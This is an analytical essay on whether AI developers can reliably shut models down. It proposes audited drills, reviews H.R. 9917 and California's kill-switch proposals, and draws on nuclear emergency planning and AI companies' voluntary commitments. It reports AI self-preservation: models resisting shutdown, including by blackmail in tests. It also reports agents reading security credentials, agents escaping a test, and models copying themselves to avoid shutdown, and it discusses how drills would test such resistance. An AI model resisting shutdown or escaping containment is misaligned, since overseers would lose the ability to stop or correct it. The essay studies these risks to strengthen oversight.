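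| Part of the claim | What a tabletop exercise can show | What a live drill can add |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether staff agree on who may give the order | Whether that person answers the phone at 3 am and can log in |
| Timely decision | How staff reason about a scenario | How long they take when customers will really lose access |
| Every copy | Whether anyone keeps a list of copies | Whether the list is complete and the command works on all of it |
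| No interference | Which kinds of resistance staff have considered | Whether a team with the model's access rights can keep a copy running |
| Dependent services | Which customers staff expect to have trouble | Which services actually fail |
| Staying off | Who may approve a restart | Whether anything restarts without approval |

To test the one-hour claim, an outside auditor could choose the date and time at random and tell only the few people needed for safety. At that time, the auditor would send the officer on duty a file of evidence and start timing the response. The chief executive should be unreachable during the drill. The file should be ambiguous, and in some drills it should describe a harmless fault, since an officer who shuts the model down every time has not shown any judgement.

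Before any shutdown order, the auditor secretly starts 20 extra copies of the model, some on research machines and some under other product names. If the officer orders a shutdown, staff stop the real service and the auditor counts how many of the extra copies they find. Finding all 20 would exclude a miss rate above 14 per cent for copies hidden in that way. Meanwhile, a team of attackers with the same access rights as the model tries to keep one copy running or bring one back. Timing ends when the cloud providers' own meters show that the last copy has stopped. Service can then return for customers, but a separate set of machines should stay off for a few days while the auditor watches for restarts.

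Four one-hour shutdown drills a year would take a service offline for less than 0.05 per cent of the time. Companies may call this too disruptive, but a promise of 99.9 per cent availability already allows for nearly nine hours of downtime a year. A sudden loss of service can still hurt someone, so a developer might begin with a small share of its customers, warn the most vulnerable ones, and extend the drill once the customers' backups have worked. The warnings would make the drill less realistic, but endangering patients to collect evidence about safety would be hard to justify.

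Even in a full drill, staff may decide faster than they would in a real emergency, because they suspect a drill and know that nobody will blame them for the outage. Four successes a year also provide little evidence about rare failures, although the times and the planted copies provide more than a count of passes would.

### When the model does not cooperate

In controlled tests, some models have tried to avoid being shut down, including by blackmail. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) treat such findings as a reason to be ready to block releases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 behaved this way, but Anthropic did not consider the behavior a major new risk.

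A developer can make this dispute matter less by designing a shutdown that works even if the model tries to prevent it. The stop command should not pass through any machine the model can alter, and its passwords should not be stored anywhere the model can read. Engineers can check both conditions by examining the network, without predicting the model's behaviour. Developers cannot assume that these conditions hold, because in July OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's own security sensors.

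The attackers in the drill provide a second kind of evidence. If skilled people with the model's access rights fail to keep a copy running for a week, resistance is at least difficult. A more capable model might still succeed, so the developer should also let a model try in a sealed environment, with instructions to stay running. This trial measures what the model can do when told to resist, not whether it would resist without being told. Even so, a shutdown that works in the trial matters more than a good guess about the model's intentions.

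### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The closest thing to a full-scale public test came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. It was responding to an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said that the ban on access by foreign nationals included its own employees, and that it disabled both models for everyone to ensure it complied.

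Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, puts the announcement that access had ended on the same day. The withdrawal therefore took less than seven hours, or less than ten if the firm was using California time. That is fast for a product with customers in many countries. But the dates don't show whether the shutdown took ten minutes or several hours, so they can't establish whether it would have met a one-hour limit.

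Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. The episode is good evidence that a developer can remove a popular model from sale at short notice and keep it unavailable for weeks. It also showed that someone at Anthropic had the authority to withdraw the model on a Friday evening.

The withdrawal is weaker evidence for the other parts of the claim. Anthropic had little to decide, because a government had already given the order. The directive concerned access by foreign nationals and did not require the models to stop running, so ending customer access did not prove that Anthropic could stop every internal copy. Anthropic's other models remained available, so the withdrawal disrupted customers less than shutting down every model would have. Above all, neither model resisted, so the withdrawal provides practically no evidence about whether an uncooperative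 system could be shut down.

The episode also showed a limit on targeted restrictions, since the government asked Anthropic to exclude one group of users and the company excluded everyone. A developer that wants to offer officials a milder option than a complete shutdown has to build and test that option too.

### What H.R. 9917 would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The provisions discussed here come from a draft dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. Lieu introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July.

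The secretary would have to issue rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law that require companies to maintain certain technical capabilities. Only four are mandatory: stopping the model from producing output, ending users' access, suspending risky accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the technology down. The secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model or moving dependent services to a backup, but the rules might leave them out. The secretary would also publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down.

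The bill requires a company to have the capability to shut a system down, but not to demonstrate beforehand that it works. The secretary could investigate a company and demand its documents, and might be able to write testing into the rules. After an order, the company confirms that it has complied, and the secretary must then verify this through an audit, telemetry (automatic reports from the running system), an on-site inspection or other forensic methods. This independent check is a strong provision, but it happens too late to reveal a faulty shutdown mechanism before an emergency.

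A separate clause makes this worse by excusing violations caused by technical defects that the company corrects within 30 days of discovery. This is sensible for faults found in a drill, but read literally, the clause would also excuse a company whose stop command failed in a real emergency because nobody had ever tried it, as long as engineers repaired it within the 30 days. The clause would protect a company that never looks for defects as much as one that looks every week.

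#### Which systems and which incidents

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company must also offer such technology to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that used a dangerous model only internally and sold nothing would be exempt.

The bill is less clear about a company that sells one model and keeps another unreleased. It defines the technology only by the cost of the computing, so the definition would include the unreleased model. But its definition of a covered company refers to technology that the company makes available, and a lawyer could argue that the duties apply only to that technology. The bill also does not explicitly mention stopping a training run. The secretary would update the definitions every year and could resolve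 these doubts, but Congress could do so more reliably by naming internal systems in the text.

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down; unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage; concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Some of these could happen well before anyone is hurt. Evidence that an incident is about to happen would not be enough, although the secretary must consider requiring companies to have milder measures ready for a credible risk. A newly discovered jailbreak, which seems to have prompted the order against Fable 5, would not by itself be a covered incident.

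The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without this exclusion, companies might avoid difficult tests for fear of triggering an order. But if a model resisted shutdown in a drill, the developer would not have to report it. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they had escaped.

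A company that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about fifteen times its daily revenue from the technology. For one earning $50 billion a year, it is about a seventh of a day's revenue, so the penalty alone might not persuade the company to obey. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene.

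### California's second attempt

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a developer to have the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. That timing would have avoided much of the federal bill's uncertainty over unreleased systems. However, SB 1047 set no time limit for "promptly", and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

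SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, did not revive the mandatory kill switch. A California Assembly analysis of the bill described it as much narrower than SB 1047, with a light-touch approach based on transparency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), developers must report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. In September 2026, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require a kill switch.

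*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom presented on 18 November, recommends requiring developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. H.R. 9917 lacks this requirement. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the shutdown procedures as "verified" and calls for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, so the recommendations also cover models that a company has not released.

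Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic news report, gives more detail about what a developer would have to show. The company would work with its cloud providers to draw up procedures for stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent experts would test these procedures periodically, partly to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The tests would address two of the hardest parts of the claim, but their value would depend on how hard the experts tried to make a shutdown fail.

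#### The threshold for an order

State officials could order an immediate halt if they had "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials might have compelling evidence of a 10 per cent chance that a model will escape control. Whether they could act would then depend on whether 10 per cent is a "serious risk", which further evidence about the model would not settle. If the legislature adopts this wording, it should specify how likely the harm has to be.

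California's officials could act before an incident, unlike the secretary under H.R. 9917, but they would still need evidence, and most of it would be inside the company. Al Bayan reports that developers would have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk and 48 hours to report other critical incidents, instead of the present 15 days. An intrusion can end long before either deadline, so the recommendations make the developer responsible for containing a problem as soon as it finds one. The state would step in when the company cannot or will not act.

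An order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance. H.R. 9917 has no comparable rule about when an order ends.

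The recommendations have some political support. CalMatters reports that governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December.

### The critics' case

One objection is that a shutdown order cannot reach every copy of a model, because people may have downloaded or stolen the weights, or the model may have copied itself. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. This objection refutes any claim that officials could switch off AI in general, but it is much weaker against a claim about a hosted model whose weights have never left the developer's control, which describes many of the most capable systems. Because a shutdown order may miss copies, tests of whether a model can copy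 itself are most useful before it has had the chance to do so.

Shutting down a model could also damage critical services. H.R. 9917 would make the secretary consider this risk when writing the rules, and companies would have to notify operators and users of an order as far as practicable. California's report treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. These provisions are reasonable, but a requirement to use the mildest effective measure helps only if milder measures exist, and an untested backup may fail when thousands of customers move to it together. Dependence also creates an awkward incentive, because the more hospitals and power companies rely on a model, the stronger its developer's argument against ever shutting it down. A regulator could counter this by requiring critical services to show that they can operate without the model before they rely on it.

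Critics also fear that officials will misuse the power, for example to punish a company that has annoyed the government. H.R. 9917 partly addresses Frazier's complaint that nobody knows who would order a shutdown, or when. It names the secretary as the person who would give the order, lists the incidents that would allow one, and requires a report to Congress after each order. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

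Companies still have little protection. The official who issued the order also reconsiders it, five days without a reply counts as a refusal, and the order stays in force in the meantime. No clause requires the secretary to give the company the evidence. Anthropic had the same problem in June, when the government did not explain its concern in its letter. The need for speed justifies letting an order take effect before a hearing, but it does not justify keeping the reasons from the company for weeks. California's proposal for a temporary injunction is better because a judge could quickly lift a baseless order, provided the court sees the evidence.

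H.R. 9917 largely supports Thierer's worry that companies will do only the legal minimum and the public will mistake this for safety. The bill requires no advance testing, and it would exempt non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders would struggle to tell a good mechanism from a poor one.

Under California's approach, the state sets the baseline and licensed auditors check it. This raises the minimum, but auditors can become lenient if they depend on the companies they inspect. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The recommendations would let the state revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence, and they suggest that officials might assign auditors to companies.

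Neither measure gives a company much reason to do better than the minimum, but publishing the results might. If developers had to disclose how long each drill took and how many planted copies their staff missed, a company that stopped its model in 20 minutes could advertise that, and one that took 58 minutes would have to explain why, even though both had met the limit.

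## Outside responders in nuclear emergency planning

A company can operate and rehearse most of the safeguards discussed so far by itself. The operator of a nuclear plant has much less control over the measures that would protect its neighbours in an accident. It cannot close a public road, order an evacuation or make a school bus driver come to work. From 1980, however, an American reactor could not normally get an operating licence unless the NRC found that people outside the company could and would do such things. The evidence for a licence therefore included third-party commitments from police forces, hospitals, bus companies and local governments. At two plants, Shoreham on Long Island and Seabrook in New Hampshire, governments refused to make any commitments, and the NRC had to decide whether it could issue a licence anyway.

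### The rules after Three Mile Island

Before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, nuclear regulators paid little attention to emergency planning outside plant sites, because they assumed that good engineering and management made an evacuation very unlikely. In December 1979 President Carter put FEMA in charge of planning for the surrounding area. According to the Federal Register (1998), FEMA reviews and approves state and local governments' plans and evaluates the exercises they hold every two years. It measures both against sixteen planning standards in NUREG-0654, which it wrote with the NRC.

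FEMA sends its findings to the NRC, which makes the final decision. Under an agreement between the two agencies, printed in the NRC's *Memoranda of Understanding* (1993), FEMA can reach one of three conclusions about a written plan: responders can carry it out with few or no corrections, it is adequate but needs corrections or a demonstration first, or it is inadequate. A finding about preparedness also requires the results of a joint exercise.

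If an organisation performs so badly in an exercise that FEMA might no longer find reasonable assurance, FEMA records a deficiency. It raises the problem with the NRC within a day or two and formally notifies the state within ten days. The responders should then correct the deficiency within 120 days, for instance by repeating part of the exercise. The NRC is stricter about faulty equipment. When explaining a later rule, the NRC (1988) pointed out that a major fault in the emergency core cooling system would mean immediate shutdown.

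### What a letter of agreement had to contain

In September 1988 the agencies published a supplement to NUREG-0654 for plants whose neighbouring governments had refused to take part. The supplement, *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (Podolak, Sanders and colleagues), kept the sixteen standards and adapted the detailed criteria under them. The operator had to identify every outside organisation it relied on and provide a letter of agreement for each. The agreements had to specify the emergency measures the organisation would provide, the criteria for putting them into effect, and how the parties would exchange information.

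A bus company's letter promising to "assist in an emergency" would fail on all three points. A better letter might commit the company to sending 40 buses with drivers to a named depot once the plant has declared a general emergency, the most serious class, and the emergency director has telephoned the company's dispatcher. The dispatcher would then report by radio as each bus leaves. The criterion on agreements does not mention deadlines, although another criterion calls for the expected arrival times of federal help. A careful planner would add a deadline, since the buses must arrive before the radioactive cloud to be of much use.

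Other criteria concerned whether responders could do what they had promised. The operator's response organisation had to be able to work around the clock for a long period and name, by job title, the person who would keep it supplied. It had to arrange both a local and a backup hospital. Responders had to retrain every year. Planners had to check telephone numbers every quarter and certify annually that the plan and agreements were current. The plan had to list tasks that might need a government's permission, such as directing traffic, blocking roads and sounding the sirens, and cite the law that reserved them for officials.

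Even a specific letter is weak evidence if nobody compares it with the others. A company that owns 40 buses might promise the same 40 to a school district and a nursing home, and each letter would look fine by itself.

Exercises were meant to expose such problems. The scenarios had to vary so that responders practised all the major elements of the plan within six years. Organisations were supposed to hold exercises in different seasons and prepare for some to start between 6 pm and 4 am. At least one exercise had to be unannounced. The people in charge also had to be free to make their own decisions instead of following a script.

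### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) had nearly finished its Shoreham reactor when Suffolk County concluded in February 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely. Long Island is narrow, and many people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to leave. The county refused to take part in emergency planning, and New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported its refusal.

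LILCO wrote its own plan, which gave its employees much of the work that police and county staff would normally do. In 1985 a New York court ruled that a private company had no legal power to perform several of these tasks, including directing traffic. An NRC licensing board then rejected the plan, largely for that reason.

The commission took a different view in July 1986, in a decision that appears in part in the First Circuit's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States* (1988). The commission reasoned that in a serious accident, the law and their public office would oblige state and county officials to help. It expected them to make their best effort and to use LILCO's plan because it was "clearly superior to no plan at all". This reasoning, which became known as the realism doctrine, solved LILCO's legal problem because the officials expected to step in had the powers the company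 lacked.

LILCO had rehearsed its plan in February 1986 without the state or the county. FEMA's regional director resigned that spring, after his superiors told him to remove a statement that the governments' absence ruled out a finding of reasonable assurance. Two years later a licensing board held that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws in the plan. One was that news of simulated road accidents travelled too slowly to the staff who had to redirect traffic.

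### Seabrook

The Seabrook nuclear plant stands on the New Hampshire coast, about two miles from Massachusetts. Its emergency planning zone extended about ten miles from the plant and included six Massachusetts communities. New Hampshire took part in planning, though some of its towns did not. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts declined to submit emergency plans for the Massachusetts communities. His objections included the difficulty of protecting summer crowds on nearby beaches.

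The plant's main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, then wrote a plan for the Massachusetts side. The company had to replace only part of the official response, whereas LILCO had to replace nearly all of it. But both cases raised the same legal question of whether a government could prevent a finished plant from operating by refusing to plan for an accident there.

### The 1987 rule and its argument

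The NRC proposed a general rule in March 1987. It received about 11,500 individual letters, 27,000 form letters that people had sent to Congress or the White House, and petitions with about 16,300 signatures. In August the House of Representatives voted 261 to 160 against barring the rule's use at the two plants. The NRC adopted the rule in October, and it took effect on 3 December.

An operator without government cooperation could now get a licence if it showed that its failure to meet the planning standards resulted wholly or substantially from the governments' refusal to cooperate, that it had made a sustained, good-faith effort to gain their cooperation, and that its own plan still provided reasonable assurance. In judging the plan, the NRC would recognise as "reality" that officials would do their best in an actual emergency. Licensing boards could presume that officials would generally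 follow the operator's plan.

The NRC based this presumption on two claims. Citing two hundred years of history, it said that American officials had always done their utmost to protect people in emergencies. It also said that governments prefer a planned response to an improvised one, a claim that comments on the rule strongly supported. If only one plan exists, officials who want to protect people and follow a plan will probably follow that one. When officials said in advance that they would never cooperate, the commission would not simply accept the statement.

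Governments could rebut the presumption, for example by offering, in good faith and in time, an adequate plan of their own that they would use. Suffolk County believed that no plan could work, but it would have had to write a workable one to show in this way that it would not follow LILCO's.

The rule also rested on a concern for fairness. In 1980 Congress had allowed the NRC to license a plant based on a "State, local, or utility plan" because legislators did not want to penalise an operator for a government's inaction. That is a good reason to let the operator present its case, but it is not evidence that anyone will respond in an emergency. The NRC recognised this and still required a finding that protective measures could and would be taken. It admitted that an operator's plan was unlikely to protect people as well as one with full government participation, and that in some cases it might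 be unable to find the operator's plan adequate.

### Objections to the presumption

The NRC presumed that officials would be willing to follow the plan, but a county executive who first opens it during an accident may not know which roads to close or which officers should close them. Podolak and colleagues assumed that absent officials would cooperate, but not that they would know the plan as well as if they had practised it, so the operator had to provide liaison staff to advise them. These staff can explain a traffic plan to a police chief, but they cannot give his officers practice in carrying it out.

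The guidance also assumed that non-participating governments had enough resources for their part of the response. Podolak and colleagues give the example of an exercise in which more cars break down than the operator can tow away. Because officials were expected to help, the shortage might not count as a planning deficiency. This seems a serious mistake, because exercises are supposed to reveal such shortages, and an untested assumption could override the result. FEMA had been reluctant to judge plans without government participation because so much of the judgement would be conjecture, and the NRC agreed to defend the assumptions against legal challenges.

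Critics also objected that an improvised response would be slower. The NRC could hardly deny this, since its own argument relied on officials preferring a plan. But it could reply that there would usually be time. Carr told Congress in 1990 that the vast majority of severe accidents would not produce lethal doses outside the plant within eight hours. If an evacuation takes six hours, officials can lose an hour to confusion and still finish within those eight. If the radioactivity arrives after four hours, some people will still be on the road, and an hour's delay will expose more of them. Carr's figure also covers only lethal doses, and lower doses can cause cancer years later.

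Responders might also look after their families first. In the Shoreham hearings, opponents of the licence presented surveys in which roughly two thirds of volunteer firefighters and school bus drivers said they would do so. LILCO's experts replied that sociologists who studied real disasters had rarely found emergency workers abandoning their posts. People surveyed about an imagined accident may not predict their own behaviour correctly. But the workers in the disaster studies were often professionals facing familiar dangers, and school bus drivers have not agreed to drive towards a damaged reactor. LILCO later proposed to use its own employees as backup drivers, which was more useful than another prediction of how the regular drivers would behave.

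A longer list of drivers helps little if the same event could keep most of them at home. Suppose a plan needs 100 drivers, 120 have promised to come, and each has a 90 per cent chance of coming. If they decide independently, at least 100 will come more than 99 per cent of the time. But they all hear the same news. If there is also a one in ten chance that a frightening report keeps most of them at home, the plan will have enough drivers only about 90 per cent of the time, and signing up more would hardly improve that figure.

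### The 1988 ruling

Massachusetts, New York, the Union of Concerned Scientists and several others challenged the rule before the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston. They argued mainly that governments that had refused to plan could not be presumed to follow the operator's plan. The court rejected the challenge in September 1988.

The First Circuit asked only whether the rule was "reasonable and defensible". Congress had told the NRC to judge emergency plans, so the court deferred to the NRC's judgment. An agency may presume a fact if there is a rational connection between that fact and the facts it has. The judges found this connection in common sense and because nobody disputed that governments prefer a planned response. They thought a government's refusal to plan did not indicate how it would act in an emergency.

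That is plausible for the government's intentions, but a government that refuses will be less prepared, since its staff will not have trained or taken part in exercises. The challengers did not seriously dispute that officials would try to help. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the rule also assumed officials would have the resources to do so, but the court did not read the rule that way and left the question undecided. The guidance by Podolak and colleagues, published the same month, did list that assumption.

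The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the prediction was correct. The court held that the NRC could reasonably make the prediction, and it considered the rule only in general. Opponents could still challenge the rule's application to a particular plant, or try to rebut the presumption in ways other than offering a plan.

### What happened to the two plants

LILCO held another exercise in June 1988, after which FEMA made a favourable finding. The NRC issued a full-power licence for Shoreham in April 1989. By then LILCO had agreed with New York State to close the plant in return for financial help that included higher electricity rates. The state took it over for one dollar. Shoreham had cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially.

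The NRC licensed Seabrook for full power in March 1990, despite continued opposition from Massachusetts. The plant began commercial operation that August and is still running. Governments therefore did not stop either plant from being licensed by refusing to plan, although New York closed Shoreham by negotiation. No accident at either plant has tested whether officials would have followed the operator's plan.

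### Whether responders appear and perform

Severe nuclear accidents are rare, so there is little evidence from real emergencies. Carr estimated that a reactor has perhaps a one in 10,000 chance of severe fuel damage per year of operation. The United States had about 110 reactors at the time, so that would mean one such accident about every 90 years.

At Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left, many times the number covered by his advice. This shows that police may face far more traffic than officials intended, but it provides little evidence about bus drivers because most people drove themselves. Some hospital staff also left, which supports the worry about families.

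After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, more than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after evacuation. Many had spent hours in vehicles without proper medical care. Besides transport, these patients needed nurses, equipment and a place ready to receive them, so an agreement that specified only the number of buses could have been met in full without protecting them.

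Evacuations in other kinds of emergency give more grounds for confidence. Sandia National Laboratories studied 50 American evacuations of at least 1,000 people each for the NRC, and concluded in 2005 that large evacuations are very effective, whether or not officials had planned them. This supports the NRC's claim that officials do their best and weakens the objection to improvised responses. But none of the 50 followed a reactor accident, in which responders cannot see the radiation and may not trust the company telling them where it is.

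Exercises provide the only regular evidence about the particular people a plan depends on. With one exercise every two years, twenty years without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 26 per cent, even if every exercise were realistic. An exercise that calls out 5 of a company's 40 buses can show that those drivers know the route, but it provides little evidence that all 40 drivers would come at three in the morning. Regulators learn more from failures. The 1986 exercise at Shoreham revealed a communication problem that reviewers could easily have missed when reading the written plan.

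### Six tests of a promise

The planning criteria and the two disputes imply six tests of when a promise counts as evidence, though the NRC never published a list of them. The table applies the tests to a bus company that has signed a letter of agreement and to a county that has refused to plan.

| Test | Bus company with a signed agreement | County that refuses to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: may the responder lawfully do the task? | Yes for driving; no for closing roads | Yes, often when nobody else may |
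| Capacity: are there enough people and equipment at any hour? | A reviewer can count buses and drivers, and look for double promises | The 1988 guidance assumed so |
| Specificity: does the promise state what will happen, and when? | The agreement must state the measures and criteria | The operator's plan does, but the county has not agreed to it |
| Rehearsal: has the responder practised the task? | Training every year; exercises every two years | The rules required no participation |
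| Incentive: will the responder want to act on the day? | Payment and reputation, against fear and family duties | A strong public duty |
| Fallback: what happens if the responder does not come? | Other companies or the operator's own staff | The operator's staff, where the law allows |

The 1987 presumption relied mainly on the county's authority and incentive to help. The county had both, but neither could make up for a lack of rehearsal. The county would have every reason to help during an accident, but before the licence was issued it had a reason not to prepare, because preparing would have made a licence more likely. The NRC could therefore be right that the county would try to help, even though the county would be unprepared.

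A fallback is most valuable when it does not depend on the same people or powers as the original promise. LILCO's backup school bus drivers met this condition because the company could train them and order them to work. Its traffic staff did not, because they needed permission from the governments they were supposed to stand in for.

A promise can also pass all six tests when it is made and fail them later, as drivers retire and towns grow. Exercises and yearly certification catch some of these changes. But Jaczko complained in 2006 that the NRC's licence renewal process prohibited a review of emergency preparedness. He wanted to reconsider that policy, and suggested that a 50 per cent change in the local population might be one reason to re-examine the whole plan.

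## Promises by others in AI safety

When the governments neighbouring a nuclear plant refused to plan, the operator had to identify every outside organisation it relied on. A similar list for an AI developer would probably include its cloud providers, large business customers, test contractors, several governments and, for some promises, its rivals. The developer's safeguards would depend on all of these acting in certain ways. The list would also include auditors and evaluators, who promise only to check and report.

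Failing to act can defeat a safeguard directly. If a cloud provider ignores a shutdown request, copies of the model keep running. If an auditor does careless work, the shutdown may still succeed, but people had less reason to trust it than they thought.

| Party | What depends on it | Usual form of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Stopping every copy on its machines and confirming that they have stopped | Contract |
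| Business customer | Keeping its own services running after a shutdown; applying the developer's restrictions to its own users | Contract |
| Test contractor | Keeping a model contained while testers provoke dangerous behaviour | Contract |
| Government | Ordering a shutdown; helping to protect model weights from hostile states | Law or public statement |
| Rival developer | Making a long pause affordable | Public statement |
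| Auditor or evaluator | Finding out whether the safeguards and the other promises are sound | Contract, sometimes within a legal framework |

A developer can sue a partner that breaks a contract, but damages arrive long after the emergency, and outsiders can rarely read the terms. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. That officer could reject a contract that let a partner delay a shutdown, but the public would not know whether this had happened. A public statement is usually weaker than a contract because the company can withdraw it.

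### How dependence accumulates

Suppose a safeguard works only if five independent parties all do their part, and each is 95 per cent reliable. The probability that all five do their part is 0.95^5, or 77 per cent. For the safeguard to work 99 per cent of the time, each party would have to be 99.8 per cent reliable.

If the parties are not independent, the chance that all five perform can be anywhere from 75 per cent, if no two ever fail on the same occasion, to 95 per cent, if they always fail together. A bigger worry is that an emergency could make every party less reliable. If each were 80 per cent reliable, all five would perform only a third of the time.

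If each of the five had an independent backup that was also 95 per cent reliable, overall reliability would rise from 77 to nearly 99 per cent. A developer can back up a cloud provider by keeping its own means of cutting off the machines, but it can't hire a substitute for a government or a rival.

### The record of voluntary commitments

The 95 per cent is an assumption, and AI companies' record of keeping past promises does little to support it. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple scored 13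 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This commitment is important because refusals and shutdown both depend on the weights being protected.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the companies with the most capable models did better than the average suggests.

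The 53 per cent is therefore closer to the share of promises that an outsider could confirm than to the share that companies kept. Someone who has to rely on a promise needs that confirmation, but the White House had set up no way to monitor what the companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify in advance what evidence would show that a company has met them.

Twenty companies made more demanding promises around the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. They said they would set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish safety frameworks, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework.

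Publishing a document takes little effort, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. If only 60 per cent of the signatories kept the easiest promise, there is little reason to assume that more would keep the hardest one. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments in the twelve published frameworks so vague that it is difficult to predict what a company would do or determine whether it has kept its word.

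### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause, even if no other company did.

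Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its unconditional commitments include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

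In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

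Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for the change. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected that a model crossing a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The political climate had turned against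 regulation. Some of the strictest measures might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are now worth nothing. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, are more sympathetic, but they argue that while the pledge stood, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. They think that publishing a report that the risk is unacceptably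 high, then releasing the model anyway, would have much less effect.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote to the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they conclude that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered expensive measures.

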